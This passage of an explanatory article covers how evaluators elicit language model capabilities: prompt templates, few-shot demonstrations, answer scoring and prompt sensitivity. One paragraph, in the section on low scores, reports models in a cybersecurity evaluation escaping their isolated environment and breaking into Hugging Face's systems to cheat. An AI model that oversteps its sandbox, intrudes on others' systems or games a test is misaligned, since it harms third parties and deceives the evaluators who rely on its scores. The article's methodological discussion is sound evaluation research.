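# Elicitation in language model evaluation: few-shot prompts, zero-shot prompts and realistic misuse tests

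## What an evaluation setup is and what its score means

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Laboratories, university groups and government institutes evaluate a model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its answers, usually to learn what it can do, such as answer science questions or repair faulty software. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and officials consult them when judging whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) described this work as a rapidly emerging part of machine learning, backed by regulatory attention and government grants.

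The *setup* of an evaluation is the full set of choices the evaluator makes to produce a score. These include how to word the question, whether to put solved examples before it, how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) the model may use, whether it can run code or search the web, and what counts as a right answer. *Elicitation* is everything done after training to bring out what a model can do on a task, from a better-worded prompt to fine-tuning (extra training on similar tasks).

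Official definitions of elicitation agree on the activity and differ a little on its aim. In the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the aim is to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, and the listed techniques include giving a model a command line, picking the best of several candidate answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other. A body that links the AI institutes of ten governments takes a broader view. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the question at hand, which need not be the upper limit. The broader definition is the more useful one here, because an evaluator who wants to know what ordinary people get from a model also has to choose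 a setup with care. (The US standards agency, which opened draft guidance for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has its own name for elicitation: performance optimisation.)

### One question, three setups

Take a school physics problem. In a *zero-shot* prompt, the evaluator states the task and gives no solved examples:

> A stone falls from rest from a height of 30 metres. Ignoring air resistance, how many seconds does it take to reach the ground? Give the answer to one decimal place.

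A *few-shot* prompt puts solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. With k of them it is a k-shot prompt, so this one is two-shot:

> A stone falls from rest from 5 metres, without air resistance. Seconds until it reaches the ground: 1.0
>
> A stone falls from rest from 45 metres, without air resistance. Seconds until it reaches the ground: 3.0
>
> A stone falls from rest from 30 metres, without air resistance. Seconds until it reaches the ground:

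The third version is a task for a model with tools:

> You can run Python code and read its output, up to ten times. Find how many seconds a stone dropped from 30 metres takes to land, ignoring air resistance. Check your result, then save it to one decimal place in a file called answer.txt.

The physics and the answer, 2.5, are the same in every version, but the ways to fail differ. Under the first prompt, a model might reply "about two and a half seconds", which a physics teacher would accept but a grading program that searches for the characters "2.5" would reject. The two-shot prompt shows the expected form of the answer and gives the model two worked examples to extrapolate from. With tools, a model can run code to take the square root, but it can also fail by saving the correct answer under the wrong file name. The tool version also needs a *scaffold*, the program around the model that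 runs its code, returns the output and lets the model continue over several steps.

Professional evaluators disagree about such details even on simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The questions and answer options are fixed, but each library uses a different prompt template. One template ends with an invitation to think step by step, another specifies an exact format for the last line of the response, and a third simply requests the letter of the right option. The default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, ranges from 0 in one library to 1.0 in another.

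### Why different models expect different prompts

Some of this variety has a good reason: models with different training respond to different kinds of prompt.

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) describes it as a probability distribution over strings of words. If a base model is given only the question about the stone, a second physics question would be a good continuation, since exam papers list questions one after another. The two-shot version works better because the most likely continuation is a number. An evaluator can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate answer instead of asking it the question.

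An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests in a conversation. Vicuna and Alpaca, two early examples, both came from the base model LLaMA. An instruction-tuned model normally treats a zero-shot question as a request for an answer, so demonstrations are optional, though they may still raise the score, depending on the model and the task.

A *reasoning model* has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), to reason at length before it answers, without being asked. The intermediate reasoning a model writes is its *chain of thought*. An evaluator can request a chain of thought from an instruction-tuned model. With a reasoning model the request is mostly redundant, and the *token budget*, the most text the model may read and write in one attempt, matters more. OpenAI's own code reflects this difference. According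 to Epoch AI, one OpenAI library opens prompts with "You are a helpful assistant" for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 but not for reasoning models, and the template OpenAI published with its gpt-oss reasoning models leaves out the instruction to think step by step.

Identical prompts can make a comparison between models unfair, because the same prompt may suit one model and work badly on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the scoring constant in every case, and to decide how far to standardise the prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. Evaluators who want to know how models respond to one particular prompt should keep it fixed, but a prompt that works badly on one model is little help in finding out what each model can do.

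### Notation for scores

S(m, T, e) is the average score of model m on tasks T under setup e. If each answer is either right or wrong, S is the share of answers the model is expected to get right. Evaluators can only estimate S from a limited number of tasks and runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the range does not prove that the setup made a difference.

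Papers often report scores without stating e. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers that evaluate language models and found 18,574 published between January 2022 and April 2026. Many current models let the user switch reasoning on or off, but of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could audit, only 21.2% disclosed which setting was used. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Such an abstract reports S(m, T, e) but draws a conclusion that leaves out both m and e.

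Three further quantities follow from S. The first is the *elicited maximum*, the highest score among the setups that a stated amount of effort allows:

> M(m, T, c) = the largest S(m, T, e) over all setups e that cost no more than c

The limit can cover computing, tokens and the evaluator's working hours. Without a limit, the maximum score would have no settled value, since somebody could always try one more prompt. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. The standard remedy is to choose the setup on one group of tasks and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, then 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. It calls the failure to separate tuning tasks from final-score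 tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The *representative score* for a group of users is the average of S over the setups that the group would use:

> R(m, T, g) = the sum over setups e of w(e) × S(m, T, e)

Here w(e) is the share of the group's use that happens under setup e, and the shares add up to 1.

An *elicitation gap* is the difference between two such scores, usually the elicited maximum minus the score under the setup the evaluator actually used. The "publication elicitation gap" in *Frontier Lag* is instead the distance between the models a paper tested and the models a reader would take it to be about. Elicitation gaps can be large. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

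Earlier work on prompt wording also contrasted maximum and average scores. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using many paraphrases of each instruction. It proposed that a company building one product should compare models by their best instruction, because it can choose that instruction and keep using it, while a model's developer may care more about performance across all the wordings. The choice of measure affected which models looked better. On a set of simple word puzzles, models derived from LLaMA matched models derived from T5, another base model, when each had its best instruction, but scored lower on average across the instructions.

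### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts 100 physics problems like the one about the stone, under four setups. The numbers are invented, and the setups might rank differently by score with a real model.

| Setup | Cost per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A: the bare question | 1 cent | 50 |
| B: two solved examples, then the question | 2 cents | 60 |
| C: the question, with room for long reasoning | 8 cents | 70 |
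| D: long reasoning and a Python interpreter | 40 cents | 85 |

The elicited maximum is 85 with a limit of 50 cents per problem and would be 70 with a limit of 10 cents. A class of school pupils types in the bare question four times out of five and switches on long reasoning the rest of the time, so its representative score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54. The members of an astronomy club have practised with prompts but cannot let the model run code. They split their use evenly between B and C, so their representative score is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65.

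So the same model scores 85, 54 and 65 on the same problems, and all three scores are correct. The elicitation gap between the pupils' score of 54 and the maximum of 85 is 31 points.

Counting a problem as solved if the model solves it in any of the four setups could give a still higher score, perhaps 92. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses this kind of measure for paraphrases, comparing the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording with the share that it answers correctly in every wording. The first share is evidence of what the model can do, even if only some wordings bring it out. But a user could get 92 out of 100 this way only by already knowing which of the four answers to trust for each problem. The elicited maximum avoids this difficulty by requiring the same setup for every task.

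### What people use a score to claim

Scores like these usually support one of three claims. A claim about the most a model can do needs the highest score elicited within a stated cost limit. A claim about what an ordinary user gets needs a representative score, which requires some knowledge of how people use the model. The third claim is about what a given misuser (a person or group that would use the model to cause harm) could get.

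The misuser claim takes the most work to establish. The AI Security Institute points out that misusers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Each kind of misuser therefore has its own range of setups. A capable team may come close to the elicited maximum, while a beginner does little better than the pupils. Even an exact score for the right person answers only part of the question. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames it as how much closer the model moves a particular actor toward a specified harmful outcome. That depends on the money, materials and expertise the actor already has, so the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice and of a state programme. The relevant quantity is *uplift*, how much better people do with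 the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, and a test of the model alone cannot measure it.

A score that supports one claim may be very weak evidence for another. In the example, the 85 doesn't show how well the model will work for the pupils, and a safety official couldn't treat the 54 as the upper limit of what the model can do.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence

High scores are more informative than low scores about the most that a model can do, because any score S(m, T, e) within the cost limit is at most the elicited maximum M(m, T, c). A single valid score of 85 shows that the maximum is at least 85, give or take sampling error, while a score of 50 shows only that it is at least 50. To show that the model cannot do better, the evaluator would have to rule out every other setup within the cost limit, and nobody can try them all. *What AI evaluations for preventing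 catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that developers must at least guard against the capabilities that a test has demonstrated, and should go further, though they cannot know how much further is enough.

Low scores also have many causes that have little to do with ability. The prompt may be ambiguous, or the grading program may misread a correct answer. Sometimes the model runs with different settings from the ones the evaluator chose. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss through several hosting companies, one of them did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who trusted the label "high reasoning" would have mistaken this setup error for a weakness in the model.

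Careful researchers limit their negative results to the conditions they tested. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used simple classifiers to read models' internal activations for signs of the capabilities that a user's request calls for, and compared the results with the models' answers to a fixed four-shot prompt. The researchers found a gap under these conditions, but they note that this does not show that the models could never give the same labels under another prompt or after other training.

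How much a low score proves also depends on how one defines a capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. Success in one setup can show partial presence, but showing absence would require failure in every setup. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires more for presence: the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts must stay above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. By that definition, failure under many ordinary prompts is evidence that the capability is not present. The capability could still be latent, the paper's term for one that prompting or steering can bring out without further training.

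A high score can also mislead, because the model may have seen the test questions in training or found the answers during the test. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way is poor evidence of how well a model can do the tasks on the test, though it is good evidence that the model can break into computers. Evaluators can at least look for cheating in the record of a run, whereas they have no record for setups that nobody tried.

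The imbalance largely disappears when the claim is about ordinary users. If the pupils use setups A and C in the stated proportions, the score of 54 is direct evidence of the results they get, and a score of 20 or 90 would be equally direct evidence. A wrong guess about how the pupils use the model would weaken that evidence.

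## Prompt wording, layout and answer scoring

On the same task, a model can know the answer and still be marked wrong because of the prompt's wording, its layout or the scoring rule.

### From template to score

The question about the falling stone becomes a multiple-choice item when the evaluator puts it into a template, a fixed layout with slots for the question and its options:

> The following are multiple choice questions about physics.
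>
> Question: A stone falls from rest from a height of 30 metres. Ignoring air resistance, how long does it take to reach the ground?
>
> A. 1.5 seconds
>
> B. 2.5 seconds
>
> C. 3.5 seconds
>
> D. 6.0 seconds
>
> Answer:

The instruction on the opening line has to match the rest of the template. If a second version of the template numbers the options from 1 to 4 but still asks for a letter, the model may well answer "B" when the grading program accepts only "2".

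The separators in a prompt, such as colons, spaces and line breaks, are tokens like any others, and they affect the probability of everything that follows. An unusual separator can make some other text a more likely continuation than the answer.

Option labels can be letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and the order of the options can also affect scores. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, prepared 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The correct answer was always in position A, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same model would have scored 23.8%.

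The last line of the template, "Answer:", doesn't specify what form the answer should take. A model might write "B", "2.5 seconds", or a paragraph of reasoning that ends in the right option. A program that reads only the first character would accept only "B".

The evaluator then has to score the output. One method is to let the model write an answer and compare it with the correct one. The other is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without having it write anything. The two methods can give different scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the correct letter is the most probable of the four, but the most probable next word in the model's whole vocabulary is "Zygote". The model gets the point if the evaluator compares only the four letters, but not if the evaluator scores the text it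 would have written.

Probability scoring has a further choice inside it, because an evaluator can compare the letters alone or the full text of each option. The probability of a full option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which programs usually compute as a sum of logarithms:

> log p(option) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + … + log p(last token, given all the others)

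Scoring each option by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities penalizes long options. Suppose the right option has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and a wrong option has a single token with a probability of 0.4. The right option's total probability is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the wrong option wins. If the grading code divides each sum by the number of tokens, the model is marked correct instead, because the average log probability is −0.22 for the right option and −0.92 for the wrong one.

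### Equivalent formats, different scores

In the best-known measurement of these effects, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats. A format is built from fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style, but it keeps the words, so all versions of a format mean the same thing.

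Testing every format on every question would have taken too many model runs, so a program chose which formats to test. It tries a format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and favours promising formats in later batches. It uses half of its runs to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. The difference in accuracy between the two is the *spread*.

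With only ten random formats for each of 53 classification tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. On one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. In a wider search over 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56, and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not remove the effect.

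Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different format. Improving a format gradually didn't work either. Over two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is the rate expected if the three accuracy scores were in random order.

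### One model, three MMLU scores

A public dispute in the same year showed how this affected published rankings. MMLU is a test of four-option questions on 57 subjects, including history and law. Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the MMLU figures in Meta's paper on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face staff found that the difference came from the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the program written by the test's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used the Harness, a library from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Stanford had produced a third program, HELM.

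The original program, HELM and the Harness all put five solved examples before each question. Their templates differed in small ways, such as whether they included a line naming the subject or the word "Choices" above the options. They also scored answers differently: the original program compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM checked the letter that the model generated, and the Harness compared the probabilities of the full options.

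| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B comfortably outscored Falcon-40B under the original program and HELM but scored lower than it under the Harness. The Harness gave the weak GPT-NeoX-20B a higher score than the other two programs did, so it was not simply stricter. The original program and HELM agreed closely despite their different templates, which suggests that most of the gap came from the Harness scoring full options and little from the wording. A bug may also have contributed. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens and estimated that it lowered LLaMA models' scores by around five points.

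EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the Harness test to match the original, and Hugging Face recalculated its leaderboard. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published results with standardised prompts and released every raw prompt and prediction so that anyone could check the scoring. It also criticised developers for still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting. Publishing the prompts makes such differences visible but does not remove them. The four libraries that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond still used different templates.

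### How much of the effect comes from the marking

The marking rule moved LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, so it may also explain much of what researchers had taken for sensitivity to prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested this idea on seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates and six benchmarks. They first marked the results by each benchmark's usual method, which used option probabilities for the multiple-choice tests. Then they had another language model judge whether each written response matched the correct answer in meaning.

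With probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

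This is strong evidence that rigid marking had exaggerated the problem, but when the judge was used, the models could also write out an answer, which may explain some of the stability. Stable rankings also don't require a language model as judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the customary program could recognise equal expressions written differently, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, using the judge raised the correlation among the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50.

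Probability scoring can be less sensitive to prompt format than scoring written answers. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single format changes, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least five points when they matched the start of the model's written answer against the correct one. With probability scoring, 11% did. The bad cases share a marking rule that is too narrow for the answers the model gives.

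Reasoning models can fail answer-extraction rules in nearly every case. Manik and Wang ran Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Their program found no final answer to mark in 96 to 98% of cases. They treat this as a failure to work with the shared pipeline and not as a clean estimate of the model's mathematical ability, so the accuracy score alone would be misleading. Their limit of 512 tokens per answer may have contributed, because a model trained to reason at length could easily reach it before giving an answer.

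### Stable averages and unstable questions

An average score can stay stable while many of the individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answers came from Gemma-2, the figure was only 52%, so nearly half the questions received both right and wrong answers. They describe the variation as minimal, which is fair for the averages but hard to accept for GPQA-Diamond.

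Changing only a prompt's tone can also shift results on individual questions with little effect on the overall score. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton business school, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, asking each question 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question." Switching between these two changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set, these shifts nearly cancelled out, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. GPT-4o-mini showed one only when a question counted as passed if most of the 100 answers were right; by that measure, it scored about seven points higher with the polite prompt.

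Rewording a prompt might greatly help a user with one particular question, but nobody can say in advance which wording will help. An evaluator with 198 questions can mostly ignore tone. The instruction to answer in a fixed form mattered more. Without it, the share of questions answered correctly on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The share answered correctly on most attempts did not change significantly for either model. The fixed form seems to have made the answers more consistent without improving the models' grasp of the questions.

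Another popular technique is to give the model a *persona* by telling it to answer as an expert in the subject, which developers' own documentation also recommends. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested this on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-70B, using 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks. The expert role raised accuracy by 1% on average, which was not statistically significant. The study that made the method popular had GPT-4 rate the overall quality of answers, including their helpfulness and relevance. Both results can be right if a persona improves how an answer reads without making it more correct. There is little reason to expect a persona to raise scores on a test of accuracy.

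Rewriting the questions has a larger effect on scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, then tested 34 models, nearly all of them open. On average, a model's answer changed at least once across the six wordings for 15 to 30% of the questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with the paraphrases. The ranking of the models changed very little.

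More models lost than gained from the paraphrases, whereas random noise from wording should have produced about as many gains as losses. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the original questions during training. Older benchmarks showed somewhat more of these losses, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not significant. The paraphrases could also have made some questions less clear, and the researchers call for further checks by hand. Either way, the familiar wording of a public test probably raises a model's score a little.

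Small benchmarks can make instruction style look more important than it is. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) phrased the same instruction as a statement, a question, an exclamation and a command, and tested ten open models. Their headline result is a 16.7-point gap between styles for Qwen 2.5-72B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. That gap is five of the competition's 30 problems, and it was measured with each token sampled in proportion to its probability. Without random sampling, the gap fell to two problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a larger benchmark, instruction style changed Llama 3.3-70B's score by three points.

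### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Inside a model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, its hidden state *h*. Two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states that differ by some amount Δh. If the difference is small, the change in the log probability of the correct answer is roughly the slope of that log probability multiplied by Δh, and a standard inequality then limits how large the change can be:

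> |change in log p(answer)| ≤ (size of the slope) × (size of Δh)

If a model drew equivalent prompts together, much as image classifiers do with pictures of the same kind of object, Δh would be small and the model's answers would be stable. In Llama 3.2-3B, Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts instead grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

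A high limit allows large changes but does not prove that they happen. The formula is also an approximation for small differences, and 70 may not be small. Their better evidence is that sensitivity fell when they forced the two hidden states to coincide at a chosen layer. All the models had at most four billion parameters, so the results may not generalize to much larger ones.

Several comparisons suggest that sensitivity declines as models improve. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base models, and that smaller models are more sensitive than larger ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, are an exception to this progress, since the paper finds them more sensitive than ordinary models of the same family. *Prompt Design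 at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which formatting affected the more capable GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 but still had some effect. Among the larger models in the paraphrase experiment, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

Easy tests explain part of this decline. GPT-4.1-mini got 96% of ARC-Challenge right in the study by Hua and colleagues, which leaves little room for any prompt to make a difference. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. A new line break will probably no longer lower a strong model's score by 50 points, but its answers to hard questions may well still change when the prompt is reworded.

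### One prompt, the average, the range or the best

Sclar and colleagues accept that a score from a single prompt is enough for someone building a product around one format, but not for comparing models.

An average over many prompts better represents the score a group of users would get, provided that the prompts resemble what those users write. Templates paraphrased by a language model may not resemble it. An average can also hide very low scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompt, about 45 points lower than with the best one.

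Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across prompts, which reveals such cases. But the range grows as the evaluator tries more prompts. They estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks, so a range is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of prompts.

An evaluator who wants the elicited maximum needs the best prompt, but luck alone can raise the highest score among several prompts. Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model always answers 40 correctly and always gets 20 wrong. On the other 40 it is right half the time, depending on accidents of wording. Every prompt is equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%. The evaluator tries several prompts on these questions and reports the highest score. The table shows the average reported score for this test and for a test of 1,000 questions in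 the same proportions.

| Prompts tried | Best score, 100 questions | Best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| 20 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 67.8% | 62.5% |

With 20 prompts and 100 questions, the evaluator reports an improvement of about six points that does not exist. On new questions, the winning prompt would score 60% again. The worst of the 20 prompts would average about 54%, so the paper would also report a spread of 12 points for a model whose accuracy does not depend on the prompt. On a test of 30 questions, just four prompts would produce a gap of about 12 points, which is not far from the largest gaps that Jang and colleagues found on AIME. Luck cannot explain the biggest spreads in the 2023 format search, since it cannot move a score by 76 points on a test of 1,000 questions.

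This inflation can end up in a paper's headline result unless the evaluator scores the winning prompt on fresh questions. The study that introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to a task, reported a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure came from picking the most successful of 11 phrases. They calculated from the study's data that the average phrase improved performance on the same group of tasks by 4.42%. In their own tests, the gain was 1%, too small to distinguish from chance.

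## Demonstration examples in the prompt

A solved example in the prompt contains information about the task, unlike an emotional phrase or a persona. With the first large language models, a few examples could raise a score by tens of percentage points. Many current models gain little from them, and some score lower with them.

A model answers differently when its prompt includes examples, even though its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

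### What an example can convey

Suppose a base model's prompt is "big:". The opposite, "small", would be a reasonable continuation, but so would the synonym "large" or the French "grand". If the line "fast: slow" comes first, the opposite becomes by far the most likely continuation.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe this as inferring which task the prompt belongs to:

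> p(answer | examples, question) = the sum over tasks t of p(t | examples, question) × p(answer | t, question)

One example can be enough to identify the task, as in this calculation with invented numbers. Before any example, the probability that the task is to give opposites is 0.2, with 0.3 for synonyms and 0.5 for French translations. The probability of answering "fast" with "slow" is 0.8 if the task is opposites, 0.01 if it is synonyms and 0.001 if it is French. Multiplying each pair gives 0.16, 0.003 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.1635. After one example, the probability of opposites is therefore 0.16 divided by 0.1635, or 98%, so a second example can add very little. Even the first adds little if the prompt already contains the instruction "Give the opposite of each word" and the model follows instructions well.

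Xie and colleagues proved their result only for simplified, artificial text, so for large models the formula is best read as an analogy. It still suggests that examples help most when the task is unclear without them.

The line "fast: slow" also shows that the answer should be a single lower-case word without an explanation, and that the inputs will be common adjectives. In a classification task, examples show the allowed answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Without them, a model might write "favourable" instead of "positive". A worked solution can also show a method for reaching the answer.

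### Separating the effects in earlier models

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They gave it no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in its prompt, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fit, so it had evidently learned most of these facts in training.

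On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, but one example lowered the score to 72.5% and several raised it to 86.4%. A passage alone doesn't show that the answer must be exactly one word. Several example passages with a blank at the end make this clear, but one was apparently too few for GPT-3 to recognise the pattern.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the examples but gave each one a random label from the allowed set, so a review that called a film dreadful might be labelled "positive". On classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy fell by no more than about five points. It fell further when they replaced the inputs with unrelated text, or the labels with random English words. So the examples helped mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout,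 and correct labels mattered little.

That result did not hold for every model. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels instead of randomising them. Small models mostly still gave the true labels, but large ones followed the reversed examples, so their accuracy against the true labels fell below chance. Evaluators testing a strong model therefore can't assume that mistakes in the examples are harmless.

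The order of the examples could matter as much as their content. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a smaller version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label more. Reordering the four reviews could change its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model favoured the label that was most common among the examples and the label of the last one. To correct for this, they replaced the review to be labelled with an empty input such as "N/A", measured how far the model still favoured one label, and rescaled its probabilities to cancel that bias.

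All these examples paired a question with a short answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning to each example. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, Google's PaLM solved 56.9% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only answers. The gain disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, which suggests that the model needed to write the steps before giving its answer.

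*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), by Boshi Wang and colleagues, reports that examples with invalid reasoning kept 80 to 90% of the performance achieved with valid reasoning, as long as the steps were relevant and in a sensible order. The models are unlikely to have learned arithmetic from incorrect examples, so the examples probably prompted them to write out steps, while the ability to get the steps right came from training.

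### Capable models gain little from worked solutions

If worked solutions help mostly by prompting a model to reason, they should stop helping once models reason without them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems). It used open, instruction-tuned models, including the Qwen2.5 series (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and the LLaMA 3 series (1 to 70 billion). Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

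Cheng and colleagues found that the zero-shot prompt did best on GSM8K once they changed the scoring program to extract the boxed answer. With the usual program, which took the last number in a response as the answer, prompts with examples had scored higher than prompts without them. In one case, the model put the correct answer, 6, in the box, but the usual program extracted 12.

They then tested whether better examples would change the result by comparing seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, using the corrected marking. These included choosing at random, choosing the problems most similar to the question, choosing those with the longest solutions, and balancing relevance against variety. Most scores were level with zero-shot or below it, and changing the number of examples made little difference. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three problems,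 and on MATH nearly every selection of examples lowered the score.

The textbook solutions may have been too simple for these models, so the researchers replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the ordinary examples but usually didn't beat zero-shot prompting. An exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than it did zero-shot.

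Examples still significantly raised the accuracy of weaker models, including LLaMA 3.2-1B and the older LLaMA 2-7B and Qwen-7B, even with corrected marking. Size alone does not explain which models benefit, because the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than Qwen-7B but did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suspect that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing. This fits the results, but they did not examine the training data.

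### Losses in reasoning models

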